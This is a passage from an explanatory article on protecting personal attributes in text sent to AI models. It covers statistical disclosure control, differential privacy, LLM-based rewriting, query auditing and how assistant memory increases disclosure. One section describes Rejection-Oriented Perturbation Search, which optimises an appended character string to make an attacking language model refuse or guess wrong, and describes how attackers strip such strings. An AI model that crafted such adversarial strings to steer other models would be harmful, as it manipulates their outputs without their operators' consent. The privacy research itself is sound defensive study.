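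The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded with 50% of the comments. Rescriber, a tool that detects and replaces personal details, succeeded 24% of the time with placeholders and 12% with vaguer wording, counting only the 78% of comments in which it found anything to change.

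Most failed rewrites left the cue in place. For example, a taxi driver wrote that passengers "respected me driving them around more". A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still suggests a driver, while ChatGPT removed the cue by changing it to "interacting with them".

People sometimes removed identifying details better than ChatGPT did. Another comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Munich Residenz, a former royal palace. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the ornate halls, so a model could still identify Munich. A participant applied secondary suppression by hand, writing about an executed man at a "local ghost story spot" and no longer calling the halls ornate.

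The researchers also sorted 124 rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common and worked in 37% of cases. Generalising worked in 67% and deleting words in 63%. Adding ambiguity worked in 71%, but only about 14 rewrites used it. The researchers had picked the rewrites to include both successes and failures, so the percentages can be used to rank the strategies but not to estimate how often each would work in general. Some participants added false details instead, which is a way of adding error.

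Other people wrote the comments, so the participants had little at stake. Participants may know better which details of their own lives are distinctive, but the hospital worker would still have to realise that a remark about meals suggests an illness.

### Three versions of the hospital message

How much detail someone can remove depends on what the message is for. Suppose the hospital worker wants advice on when to eat during night shifts. The table shows three ways to mask the message and the probability of diabetes a stranger would estimate from each. The 63% and 8% come from the earlier example. The 34% assumes that 24% of people with diabetes and 4% of others would write the second version's remark about meals.

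| Version | Estimated probability of diabetes | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 63% | None |
| Light: "I'm on nights again, I was running late, and with these new tablets I can't skip meals." | 63% | Almost none |
| Medium: "I'm on nights again, and I can't skip meals." | 34% | The assistant doesn't know that medicine is involved |
| Heavy: "When should I eat if I work nights?" | 8% | The assistant gives general advice, which may be unsafe |

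The light version removes the hospital and replaces the late tram with an unspecified delay. This makes the writer much harder to identify, and the assistant can still suggest carrying a snack because meals may be late. This version is clearly worth using, but it does not hide the illness.

The medium version, which deletes the most sensitive phrase, is a poor compromise because a stranger's estimate is still more than four times the population rate, while the assistant no longer has a reason to mention low blood sugar or suggest asking a pharmacist.

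The heavy version hides the illness, so the assistant may repeat the advice night workers often hear, which is to eat little between midnight and morning. That could be dangerous for someone taking certain diabetes tablets. The assistant needs to know about the illness to account for it, so no rewording can fully hide it and still get safe advice.

If the writer only wants to complain about the night on a forum, the tablets and the meals can both be removed without weakening the complaint. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, build this idea into a tool that identifies the purpose of a message, limits how much of each attribute may show, and removes cues that the purpose does not require. On one set of Reddit-style texts, it reduced an attacker's accuracy from 65.0% to 35.3%, about the same as adversarial anonymisation (36.5%), and kept more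 of the text's utility. On SynthPAI, it hid less than adversarial anonymisation, with attacker accuracy at 41.0% compared with 33.4%. The paper's utility score is also higher when the original wording is kept, which favours a tool that edits lightly.

A better test of utility would examine the answer the masked message receives. Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) use two such tests in *Adaptive Text Anonymization*. For clinical case descriptions, they measure whether a model can still choose the right diagnosis after masking. For prompts to ChatGPT, they have a model compare the answer to the original prompt with the answer to the masked one. The medium version of the hospital message would score well on a test of similar wording, but a test of the answer could show that the warning about low blood sugar had disappeared.

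### When a stronger attacker arrives later

A public post can remain online after stronger models replace the one used to check its safety. In tests of TRACE on SynthPAI, Llama 2 inferred 24.6% of the attributes from the edited comments, while Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred 34.7% from the same comments. Testing only with Llama 2 would have underestimated the risk by about ten percentage points. Newer models have since overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its figure may also be too low.

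Small oversights add up. Suppose a post contains five cues, and each has a 10% chance of escaping today's checking model but not a later one. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one cue survives for the later model to find is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Removing information protects the writer for longer than disguising it. A better model may correctly interpret a disguised clue that current models misinterpret. But if a post mentions only "a city" and contains no other clue to which one, it gives a better model no additional evidence.

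Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh report that when they penalised only the attacker's correct guesses, GRASP learned to keep revealing details and reword them just enough to mislead the training attacker. The stronger test attacker could still recognise the clues, so they penalised every confident guess, right or wrong. Their explanation is plausible, but the measured benefit was small. On the hard texts, the test attacker scored almost the same against both versions after two rounds of editing. After three rounds, it scored 37.7% with the broader penalty and 39.5% without it.

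Oh and colleagues repeated their evaluation with two other models as the attacker, and the ranking of the anonymisation methods hardly changed. A ranking that is stable across attackers can help in choosing a tool, but it does not show how much a future model will recover from that tool's output.

A company that holds transcripts can retest them whenever a stronger model appears, and mask more before it shares them with anyone else. The hospital worker can edit or delete a forum post, but cannot change the copies others have already saved.

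## Adding error

Agencies also protect data by adding errors to some of it. These errors mostly cancel out when someone analyses thousands of records, but a person in a conversation needs one correct answer, and an error in that answer has no others to offset it.

### Noise, swapping and PRAM

Noise addition suits numbers. Suppose an agency adds a random amount to each of 10,000 incomes, with an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of £2,000. The typical error in the average income is then only

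2,000 / √10,000 = £20,

although each person's published income is still off by about £2,000.

Noise distorts other statistics predictably. If its variance is α times the variance of the original values, the published variance is too large by a factor of 1 + α, and the correlation between two noisy variables is too small by the same factor. With α = 0.2, a correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.5. A researcher who knows α can correct for this. But Hundepool and colleagues report that agencies seldom use simple noise, because it gives little protection. An error of £2,000 hides almost nothing about someone who earns £5 million. An agency can instead multiply each value by a random factor, which gives large values large errors.

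In targeted record swapping, the agency looks for households that stand out in their area, pairs each with a household elsewhere that matches it on chosen characteristics, and swaps their addresses before it builds any tables. An intruder who recognises an unusual household cannot be sure that it lives there. Information loss rises quickly as more records are swapped, and Hundepool and colleagues warn that swapping more than about 10% of records can destroy a lot of information.

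The post-randomisation method, or PRAM, suits categories. The agency changes each person's category with a known probability. In the handbook's example, a file lists 110 men and 90 women, and each entry for sex has a 10% chance of changing. On average, the new file lists 108 men, made up of 99 real men and 9 women. A researcher who knows the 10% can work backwards to the true number of men, m:

0.9m + 0.1(200 − m) = 108, so m = 110.

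Chance makes the published count vary around 108, so in practice the estimate is slightly off. Britain's statistical office used PRAM on a sample of records from the 2001 census.

PRAM can also produce impossible people, such as a man with ovarian cancer, and an intruder can tell that the agency changed those records. The agency can prevent this by changing sex and illness together and giving impossible combinations a probability of zero.

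### Synthetic data

An agency can also fit a statistical model to its file and use the model to generate records of invented people. Some risk of identification remains, even though no published record belongs to a real person. A model that fits the original file too closely can reproduce real records. An invented person may also match a real one by chance, even in salary and mortgage, and Hundepool and colleagues doubt that the real person would be satisfied with the explanation that a computer generated the record.

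The invented file also keeps only the relationships that the agency built into its model. Hundepool and colleagues ask why an agency would not publish those relationships as statistics instead. The simulated mental health conversations in Wang and colleagues' study had a similar weakness, because they included too much about symptoms and too little about age and sex.

A company could release synthetic transcripts instead of real ones, and researchers could use them to study how people ask for advice. Synthetic data cannot help the hospital worker, because the assistant needs the worker's real message to give advice that fits their situation.

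### One person needs one answer

If a privacy tool applied PRAM to the illnesses that 10,000 people mention to an assistant, with a 10% chance of changing each one, the provider could still estimate how many of its users have diabetes. But about 1,000 people would receive advice for an illness they don't have. The provider could not find these people to correct the advice, because if it could tell whose illness had been changed, an intruder could too.

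False details do no harm when the answer does not depend on them. The hospital worker could change the late tram to a late bus and get the same advice about meals. Changing the illness could make the advice wrong, because the advice depends on it.

A writer could instead add false details and keep the true one. For example, the hospital worker could ask how to eat on night shifts with diabetes tablets, with steroids and with certain painkillers, then read only the relevant answer. The assistant can still give correct advice, but the question doesn't reveal which of the three medicines the worker takes. This works for a single question, but a follow-up about low blood sugar would reveal that it is the diabetes tablets.

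### Differential privacy and randomised response

Differential privacy measures how much protection random error gives. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A method M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set of results R,

Pr[M(D) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in R].

In the central form of differential privacy, an agency holds everyone's true data and adds noise before publishing results. When ε is small, any published result is almost as likely without a particular person's record as with it.

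In the local form, each person adds the error before sending anything, so nobody has to trust whoever collects the data. The guarantee then has to hold for any two inputs x and y that a person might send:

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) = z], for every output z.

Randomised response, which dates from 1965, is the classic local method. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) describes a version in which each person in a survey flips a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or at random. For a yes-or-no question, people give the true answer 75% of the time, because half of the random answers are also true. A true answer is then three times as likely as a false one, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

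At ε = 1, a person reports the truth with probability

e / (1 + e) = 2.718 / 3.718 ≈ 73%.

Suppose someone reports having diabetes under this scheme, and that 8% of people have it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the report is true is

(0.08 × 0.73) / (0.08 × 0.73 + 0.92 × 0.27) ≈ 19%.

A report of diabetes raises a reader's estimate that the person has it from 8% to 19%. The person can still plausibly deny it, because most people who report diabetes do not have it. Among 10,000 people, about 585 of the 800 with diabetes report it, as do about 2,474 of the 9,200 without it. A researcher who knows that each report has a 73% chance of being true can still work back from these 3,059 reports to the true rate of 8%, with a typical error of about one percentage point. With only 100 people, the typical error would be about ten points, making the estimate useless.

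The parameter ε limits how much any output can change a reader's estimate, because no output can multiply the odds by more than e^ε. The table shows how high an estimate of 8% could rise.

| ε | Largest possible change in the odds | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 19% |
| 3 | × 20 | 64% |
| 10 | × 22,026 | More than 99.9% |

In the earlier example, people with diabetes were 20 times as likely as others to write that they had new tablets and couldn't skip meals. That unprotected remark is therefore as revealing as a randomised answer at ε = 3. A method that guarantees only ε = 10 could in principle reveal far more.

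### Private training, private statistics and private rewriting

Developers and researchers use differential privacy in three ways that are easy to confuse, because all three share a name and a parameter.

| Use | Where the error goes | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| Private training | The adjustments a developer makes to a model during training | What the model reveals about one person's training data |
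| Private statistics | A figure computed from many people's chats | What the figure reveals about one person's chats |
| Private rewriting | One message, before it leaves the writer's device | What the rewritten message reveals about the original |

During training, each example slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model. In private training, the developer limits the size of each adjustment and adds noise. This makes it harder for the model to repeat someone's address, because the model would have turned out much the same without that person's data.

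Differentially private training puts no limit on what the model can infer from a new message. The guarantee compares a model trained with the hospital worker's data to one trained without it, when both are given the same message. Even if ε were zero, the model would estimate the probability of diabetes at 63%, because the medical knowledge comes from other people's data, as in the smoker's case. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise private training and still use the model to profile every user.

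Private statistics work well, as noise does in a survey, because each person has little effect on the total. Suppose a provider publishes the number of users who asked about meals on night shifts. One person can change this count by at most one, so at ε = 1 an error of one or two is enough to hide anyone, and a count of 3,000 is still accurate. The guarantee covers only the published number and does not restrict the provider, which has the original chats.

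Only private rewriting would protect the hospital message from the assistant that reads it, and here the mathematics is unforgiving. The local guarantee has to hold for any two messages, so it must be hard to tell whether a rewritten text began as a remark about tablets or a request for a cake recipe. It also covers anything computed from the rewritten text, including the assistant's reply. Suppose ε is 1 and the assistant warns the hospital worker about low blood sugar 90% of the time, so it leaves the warning out 10% of the time. It can then leave the warning out for anyone else at most

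2.718 × 10% ≈ 27%

of the time. People who ask for a cake recipe would get the warning in at least 73% of replies. No cleverer rewriting method can avoid this, because it follows from the definition.

Researchers therefore use much larger values of ε for text, often 10 and sometimes more than 1,000. Mattern and colleagues point out that a large ε keeps the text useful to its intended readers, but that the text may be just as useful to an attacker. At such values the formal limit rules out almost nothing, so researchers can only measure the remaining protection by experiment.

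### Rewriting word by word

Most early methods treat each word separately. They represent every word as a list of numbers, chosen so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then add noise to a word's numbers and replace the word with one whose numbers are close to the result, so "tablets" might become "pills" or, with more noise, an unrelated word such as "trousers".

The guarantee applies to one word at a time. If a tool uses ε for each word, the limit for a text of n words is nε. The hospital message has 19 words, so a seemingly safe ε of 1 per word adds up to 19, which would allow a reader's odds to change by a factor of about 178 million.

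A word-level guarantee does not protect an attribute that several words suggest together. Suppose five words in a message each hint at diabetes. At ε = 1, each word could still multiply the odds of diabetes by up to 2.7 after rewriting, and all five together by up to 148. An estimate of 8% could then rise to 93%, even though no single word could have raised it above 19%. This is the worst case the guarantee allows, and a particular tool may leak less.

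A tool could also change every revealing word and leave the inference intact. If "tablets" becomes "pills", "skip" becomes "miss" and "meals" becomes "dinners", the writer can deny having typed any of the original words, but a reader will still suspect diabetes. Many word-level tools make this more likely because they use a weaker guarantee, metric privacy, which gives less protection between words that are further apart in meaning. It hides whether the writer typed "tablets" or "pills" much better than whether the writer typed "tablets" or "trams". Mattern and colleagues add that these distances grow with sentence length, so the advertised ε can look small while the real privacy loss keeps growing.

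Word-level tools also preserve the structure of a text. They replace words one at a time, so they hide neither its length nor its word order, and their formal guarantee covers only texts of equal length. Mattern and colleagues compare an author who writes "Today I feel great" with one who writes "I feel great today". Word-by-word replacement does not remove this difference, and other researchers have identified authors from sentence structure alone.

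The results often read badly. Mattern and colleagues tested one word-level method on 1,000 random words and counted how often it replaced a word with one of a different part of speech, such as a noun with an adjective. This happened to 17.3% of the words at ε = 8 and 7.8% at ε = 10, which would mean a probable grammatical error about every six words at the first setting and every thirteen at the second. Their experiments suggest that even these settings give little privacy.

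Language models make the attack easier because they can use the remaining context to undo the changes. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) describes attacks in which a model tries to reconstruct the original text from the output of a word-level tool. If "pills" and "dinners" are left unchanged near an out-of-place "trousers", a model can often guess which word "trousers" replaced.

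### Rewriting the whole text

Other methods use a language model to rewrite the text. Some compress the whole text into one list of numbers, add noise to it, and turn the result back into words. Others paraphrase the text, choosing each new word partly at random. Paraphrasing can change the word order and length, which word-by-word replacement can't. But *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the total ε of methods that work on whole sentences or documents can still grow with output length.

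*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) compared six rewriting methods, including one that replaces words individually. In one example, a customer review said that a product had helped after one use and asked that nobody share the reviewer's name or email address. At ε = 1,000, one paraphrasing method returned the review almost unchanged, while a method that adds noise to the whole text produced a string of unrelated words. At ε = 10, the paraphrasing method also produced nonsense, another method produced "I am being used by Asos," and a third returned nothing.

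The same ε clearly means different things for different methods, so Li and colleagues measured how much each one really reveals. They showed a language model a rewritten text and two possible originals, and asked it to pick the right one. If it is right with probability p, the measured loss of privacy is about

ln(p / (1 − p)).

The score is zero when the model does no better than a coin flip and about 2.2 when it is right 90% of the time. The two methods that add noise to the whole text scored close to zero, even at an official ε of 1,000 or more, while the other four scored much higher. The test compares the methods fairly, but it measures how well a model picks out an original from two candidates, which is a different task from inferring an attribute.

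Li and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could still infer the sex of people who wrote reviews on the website Trustpilot. As in the first test, methods that rewrite word by word or choose each new word at random kept the reviews more useful but hid the writers' sex less well, and the methods that hid it best substantially damaged the text.

Another test, in *IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024), measured how well a language model could infer personal attributes from 525 synthetic Reddit comments after they were rewritten with DP-BART, one of the methods that add noise to the whole text. The model correctly inferred 71.2% of the attributes from the original comments. At ε = 1,000 it inferred 27.8%, but a judging model gave the rewritten comments a utility score of only 39.1 out of 100. The attacking model never inferred an occupation correctly at this setting, because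 the comments no longer meant anything. At ε = 2,500 the utility score was 91.9, and the attacking model correctly inferred 62.5% of the attributes.

At ε = 2,500, Li and colleagues found that the same variant of DP-BART often drifted into generic text unrelated to the original, while Frikha and colleagues found that it changed almost nothing. The two groups used different texts and perhaps different settings. Someone who knows only that a tool runs at ε = 2,500 cannot predict whether it will copy their message or replace it with unrelated text.

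A tool can keep more meaning by rewriting less. *DP-IPI* (2026) randomises only the details in hospital admission notes that software flags as indirect identifiers. The notes stayed about as useful as the originals, whereas rewriting the full text made them less useful, especially at low ε. But a method that heavily rewrote the full text gave the best protection against attempts to identify patients. Rewriting only flagged details also weakens the guarantee, because any cue that the software misses stays in the text unchanged. Such software may well miss a remark about not skipping meals.

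### Replacing true cues with false ones

Frikha and colleagues introduced a method that makes no formal promise but hides attributes much better. IncogniText tries to make the attacker confident of something false. It uses the loop from adversarial anonymisation, in which one model guesses an attribute and another edits the text, with three changes:

1. The editing model has a false value to aim for. If the attribute is income, it rewrites the text as if someone with a different, chosen income had written it.
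2. The editing model can also receive the true value, so that it knows what to hide.
3. The loop stops as soon as the guessing model gets the attribute wrong.

The table shows the results on the synthetic comments, with a small Microsoft model called Phi-3-small as the attacker.

| Version | Editing model | Attributes inferred correctly | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | None | 71.2% | 100 |
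| Adversarial anonymisation | Phi-3-small | 43.2% | 98.8 |
| False cues | Phi-3-small | 7.2% | 92.2 |
| False cues | Llama 3 (70B) | 13.5% | 92.2 |
| False cues | Llama 3 (8B) | 15.4% | 91.4 |

Adding the false value accounts for most of the drop in the attacker's accuracy. Stopping at the first wrong guess reduced accuracy from 43.2% to 36.0%, adding the false value reduced it to 9.5%, and also giving the editing model the true value reduced it to 7.2%. On 196 real Reddit comments, the full method reduced accuracy from 73.0% to 12.8%, compared with 40.8% for adversarial anonymisation.

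The best figure, 7.2%, overstates how well the method works, because Phi-3-small edited the text, decided when to stop and then acted as the attacker. The editing therefore continued until that same model was wrong. The Llama results, at around 14%, better indicate how the method performs against an attacker that the tool has not already tested against. Even they may be too low, because a stronger attacker could notice true cues that the editor left behind.

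An accuracy of 7.2% is also suspiciously low, because random guessing would be right about 13.5% of the time, based on the figures Yan and colleagues report for the same comments. An attacker who does worse than chance learns which answer to rule out. This is most obvious for an attribute with two values. If a tool always makes women sound like men and men sound like women, anyone who knows that a writer uses it can reverse their guess. PRAM avoids this by leaving many values unchanged, so a reader never knows whether a particular value is false.

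Frikha and colleagues also recognise a weakness: someone who reads many texts by the same person may notice that one value never appears and conclude that it is the true one. They suggest choosing the value at random from all the options, including the true one, or using randomised response, but leave this for future work. Randomised response would make adding false cues very similar to PRAM, but its guarantee would cover only the choice of value, not any true cues that remain in the text.

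Contradictions are harder to avoid in conversation than in a survey file. An agency can list the impossible combinations of sex and illness, but a false cue can clash with the rest of a message in too many ways to list. If a tool made a hospital worker sound retired but left in a mention of the night shift, the reader would know that the writer was hiding something, and perhaps what.

False cues can also harm the writer when they are believed. An insurer that believes a false hint of heart disease may charge as much as it would have charged for diabetes. Bad advice is a more immediate danger. Suppose the tool hides the suspected diabetes by making the tablets sound like thyroid medicine, which people usually take on an empty stomach: "On nights at the hospital again, the tram was late, and with these new tablets I have to wait before I eat." The assistant might sensibly suggest taking them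 at the start of the shift and eating later. For someone on certain diabetes tablets, that could cause the low blood sugar the writer was trying to avoid. If the assistant saves the false illness as a fact about the writer, its later advice will be wrong too.

The heavy version of the message in the previous section, which asked only when to eat on night shifts, was also risky. But it clearly lacked detail, so a careful assistant could ask about medicines. A false cue gives the assistant a reason not to ask. The utility scores in the table would not reflect this risk, because the judging model compared the wording and meaning of the texts, and nobody tested the advice they produced. A false cue is much safer in a forum complaint, where no reply depends on the facts.

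### Making the attacking model decline

Yan and colleagues' Rejection-Oriented Perturbation Search (RPS) leaves the message unchanged and appends a string of characters that makes an attacking model refuse to guess.

The software finds this string by trial and error. It starts from a short handwritten phrase, replaces a few pieces at random, and keeps any change that makes the attacking model more likely to begin its answer with "I". Once that probability reaches 80%, it searches for changes that make the next word "cannot" or "apologize". Each stage can take up to 10,000 attempts. The method requires the probabilities that the attacking model gives to its next words, so Yan and colleagues used it only on open models they could run themselves.

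For models that start to refuse and then answer anyway, a variant searches for a string that makes a chosen wrong answer more likely. It reduced accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3% on one version of Alibaba's Qwen model. Like IncogniText, the variant always targets a false value, so a reader who knows about it can rule that value out.

RPS looks almost perfect until the attacker responds to it. The table shows the percentage of attributes that two versions of Meta's Llama inferred correctly from the synthetic comments.

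| Test | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.7 | 57.1 |
| RPS | 1.7 | 0 |
| RPS, but the attacker cuts off the last 8 to 64 characters | 27.4 | 0.8 |
| RPS, but the attacker first has GPT-4o remove odd text | 23.6 | 33.9 |

Yan and colleagues stress that RPS still prevented many correct guesses. But both responses are crude, and an attacker could repeat them with different settings until the model answered. The second is also more elaborate than necessary, because an attacker who can pay GPT-4o to clean the comments can instead ask it to infer the attributes. It inferred 71.2% of them from the unprotected versions.

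The strings do work on some models they were not optimised on. Yan and colleagues optimised one string jointly on three Llama models, and it reduced the accuracy of two newer Llama models to 6.9% and 0%. All five models belong to the same family, so we can infer little from this result about how a model from another company would respond.

If a writer wants advice from the assistant reading the text, a string that makes the model decline to infer an illness might also make it decline to give advice that depends on the illness. Yan and colleagues measured utility by how similar the protected text was to the original, which was about 98%, and not by whether an assistant could still help.

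RPS also differs from every method that agencies use, because it removes no evidence. A colleague who reads the hospital message can ignore the strange string at the end and still see the tablets and the meals, which are as strong evidence as before that the writer has diabetes. Any future model that the string does not affect can infer diabetes from the same evidence.

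## Disclosure that builds up over time

A statistical agency can protect each table it publishes and still reveal someone's answers, because a reader can combine the tables. Conversations have the same problem, since people often use one assistant for months and details from different conversations can be combined.

### Two harmless totals

Suppose a hospital reports that 15 of its 200 night staff have diabetes. A second report leaves out anyone who joined that month and counts 14 cases among 199 staff. Each report looks harmless on its own because it covers about 200 people. But the two differ by one person and one case, so anyone who knows who joined that month learns that that person has diabetes. Statisticians call this differencing.

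Mismatched categories can have the same effect. In an example from Hundepool and colleagues, one table shows six men in an area who work under 20 hours, and another shows seven who work under 25. One man must therefore work between 20 and 24 hours, although neither table shows that range separately. Agencies prevent this by using the same age bands, hours bands and district boundaries in everything they publish. They also check that someone with both the public and research versions of a survey learns no more from the two together than from one alone. Surveys that return to the same people are harder to protect, because a change between two rounds can reveal an event such as a divorce.

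An agency can also add small errors to its counts, so that subtracting one total from another gives an unreliable answer. With the cell key method, a count that appears in several tables gets the same error each time, so nobody can remove the error by averaging.

These precautions have counterparts in conversation. Someone who tells an assistant that they are in their thirties, and later that they are over 35, has revealed that they are between 35 and 39. A writer who changes the late tram to a late bus should keep to the bus, since mentioning a train the next day would show that the detail is false. Deleting a remark from a forum post can draw attention to it, because a reader who saved the earlier version can see what the writer wanted to hide.

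### Checking each question against past answers

Some agencies let users query a database instead of publishing fixed tables. These agencies can audit the queries by checking each new one against past answers and refusing to answer if the combination would reveal someone's data.

Such combinations can be hard to spot. Suppose a user asks how many people in three small groups have diabetes:

- Ana, Ben and Cal: one
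- Ben and Dee: one
- Ana and Dee: one.

No single count reveals who has diabetes. But Ana and Ben must each differ from Dee, so either both have diabetes or neither does. Their group of three has only one case, so neither does, and Cal and Dee must both have it. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* uses the same equations to show that an auditor has to consider which values are possible. If the unknowns could be any numbers, the three equations would have many solutions.

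*The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) names two main problems with refusing queries. Keeping track of past queries takes a lot of computation, and several users can divide the questions among themselves so that no single user's history looks dangerous.

### How epsilons add up

Differential privacy has a simpler way to keep track. As slides from NIST, the US standards agency, explain, a release with parameter ε₁ and another with ε₂ have a combined limit of ε₁ + ε₂. Ten reports at ε = 1 therefore have a total of

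10 × 1 = 10,

which is almost no protection, because at that level an estimate of 8% could rise above 99.9%.

This is the worst case, but repeated answers also reveal a lot in a typical case. At ε = 1, a randomised answer is true 73% of the time. If someone with diabetes answers the same question ten times with fresh randomness, about seven answers will be yes and three no. The four extra yeses multiply the odds that the person has diabetes by e⁴, or about 55, which raises an initial estimate of 8% to 83%. To keep the total ε at 1, each answer would need an ε of 0.1 and would be true only 52.5% of the time.

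Someone who randomises the answer once and then repeats it keeps the total at 1, but only if they recognise the question when it is reworded. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) points out that differently worded queries can mean the same thing, and that in a rich enough query language no procedure can always tell whether two queries do.

The total ε grows quickly in conversation. The median user in the donated ChatGPT histories sent 427 messages, so a tool that rewrote each one at ε = 1 would reach a total of 427.

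### Three vague messages

Suppose the hospital worker spreads the details of the original message over a week. The table reuses the earlier invented figures for a city of 1,000,000 people and treats the remarks about meals and tablets as separate pieces of evidence.

| Message | People who fit it alone | People who fit all so far | Probability of diabetes from it alone | Probability from all so far |
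|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: "On nights at the hospital again." | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8% | 8% |
| Wednesday: "The tram was late, and I can't skip meals." | 300,000 | 3,000 | 34% | 34% |
| Friday: "I've started some new tablets." | 50,000 | 150 | 22% | 63% |

A privacy tool that checked each message separately would find that each one fits at least 10,000 people and that none puts the probability of diabetes above 34%. Together, the messages fit 150 people and make diabetes more likely than not. Friday's message looks safer than Wednesday's, but it harms privacy the most because of the messages that came before it.

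Only someone who knows that one person wrote all three messages can combine them. An AI provider knows this from the account, and forum readers know it from the username. Using a new username for each post would make the posts harder to link, unless the writing or the subject showed that they came from the same person.

### What a log of disclosures would need

A tool could audit a conversation by logging what the user has already revealed. The log would need to include more than stated facts, because the hospital worker never states the illness.

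| What to record | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the text implies, and how strongly | "Can't skip meals" suggests diabetes, at 34% | Several weak cues can add up to a strong one |
| Who received it | The AI provider, but not the restaurant that delivers meals | Cues add up only for a recipient who has all of them |
| When | The tablets first came up on Friday | Night shifts end, and a change can reveal when treatment began |
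| Earlier versions | A forum post before the writer deleted the tablets | A reader can compare the versions |
| Refusals and uncorrected guesses | The writer ignored a question about diabetes | Silence can be evidence |

The column of recipients raises the problem of colluding users, since recipients may share data. Treating the provider and the restaurant as separate leaves out what they could learn by doing so, but assuming that everyone shares everything will block safe messages.

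Keeping the log would also require recognising that "I can't skip meals" and "I have to eat every few hours" reveal much the same thing. A language model can usually match such phrases, but it may miss some.

A log of everything someone has implied about their health, job and home is itself a risk, because it would be a profile of that person. By contrast, an agency's auditor already holds the confidential data, so a list of past queries adds little risk. The safest place for the user's log is probably their own device.

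### Why refusing can give the answer away

A refusal can reveal what the auditor meant to protect. Shmatikov describes an example by the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A user asks how many sick days three nurses took in total, and the answer is 15. The user then asks for the highest number any of them took, and the database refuses to answer. The highest number would reveal each nurse's total only if it were 5, since the three totals would then have to be equal, so the user can infer from the refusal that each nurse took five days.

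The solution is for the auditor to decide whether to answer from the past questions and answers alone, without looking at the true answer. The user could then have predicted any refusal, and so learns nothing from it. However, the auditor refuses more often this way. Once it has released the total of three numbers, it must always refuse to give the highest, because the three might be equal.

People seldom follow such a rule. Suppose a chatbot asks the hospital worker whether the tablets are for diabetes, and the worker changes the subject. If 30% of people with diabetes would do this and 10% of people without it, the deflection triples the odds that the worker has diabetes, raising the estimate from 63% to 84%. To reveal nothing, the worker would have to deflect every question about medicines, including those with a harmless answer, and would then be unable to get advice about the tablets.

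### An assistant that remembers

Many assistants now keep a record of past conversations and consult it before they reply. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) tests whether this changes what users later reveal.

Claude Sonnet 5 played 300 users, each based on a real respondent to the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Each user brought 80 everyday requests to an assistant, one per session, with at most ten exchanges per session. Four models served as the assistant: two versions of GPT-5.6, a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model. After every session, the model added a summary to the user's record. The assistant read the record before replying in some runs but not in others. The record grew in both cases, so any difference between the records came from how memory changed the conversations.

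After every fifth session, the model read the whole record and guessed 24 attributes. Eight came from the Reddit study, including age, job and income, but with marital status in place of relationship status. Seven described the household: its number of children, size, type, income, housing tenure, kind of building and vehicles. The other nine were employment status, citizenship, race, Hispanic origin, disability, health insurance, military service, school enrolment and internet access. None of the 24 was a specific illness.

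Two automatic judges also checked what each user message disclosed:

- The direct judge decided whether the message stated or confirmed a value. Answering "yes" to "Are you married?" counted. This judge did not see the user's true profile.
- The inferable judge decided whether the message, read with the conversation so far, made some values much more likely than others. It saw the true profile, but had to find evidence in the text.

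On samples of 200 decisions each, they agreed with human labels 92% and 88% of the time.

After 80 sessions, the models guessed 59.3% of the attributes correctly when the assistant had used its memory, and 53.3% when it had not. The score gives less weight to attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. Both figures include easy guesses, such as that someone has health insurance, so the six-point gap is more informative than either figure alone. The gap grew to nearly eight points when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the same records.

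### How large the feedback is

Kaneko and colleagues attribute the gap to a feedback loop. In one run, a user mentioned changing shifts, and the assistant treated this as known in a later session. The user agreed and added a detail, which then went into the record too. In the hospital worker's case, an assistant might write, "Since your tablets mean you eat at fixed times, pack a snack." The worker might reply that the diabetes nurse suggested the same thing.

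The timing supports this explanation. In the opening message of a session, before the assistant had replied, users gave away a specific value about equally often with memory (21.2% of messages) and without it (20.5%). In later messages, the rates were 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without it.

To measure the feedback, the researchers continued some runs from session 40 for ten more sessions, while another model edited the assistant's replies to remove every direct or indirect mention of some attributes. Users then revealed 37 new values per 1,000 of these attributes, compared with 58 per 1,000 for attributes the model left alone, a drop of 21. Tests of single replies predicted a drop of about 9 from the effect on the user's next message alone. The actual drop was 2.3 times as large. More than half of it came later, because the disclosures that the edits prevented could not prompt others.

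Wrong guesses also persist. When the assistant carried a wrong value forward, users corrected it 31% of the time, and the model guessed the same wrong value again at the next check 33% of the time. When a filter stopped users from stating their attributes, the correction rate fell to 3% and the repeat rate rose to 52%.

Under that filter, refusals were informative too. When the assistant mentioned health insurance, uninsured users declined to discuss it 21% of the time, compared with 7% for insured users. After a refusal, the model's accuracy rose from 27% to 41% for uninsured users and fell from 90% to 71% for insured users. Refusals therefore exposed some uninsured users, but also led the model to mislabel some insured ones. However, Claude decided when users refused, and real people may find other subjects sensitive.

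A small trial suggests that the loop also works on people. Eight participants each had 30 sessions about their own lives, with the assistant's memory alternating between on and off every five sessions. The researchers had told them not to state any of eight attributes. Across the group, the model first got 31 attributes right while memory was on and 7 while it was off, and the count was higher with memory on for every participant. For seven of them, the model correctly guessed at least one attribute that they did not remember stating. Eight people are too few to show how large the effect is.

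### Which remedies work

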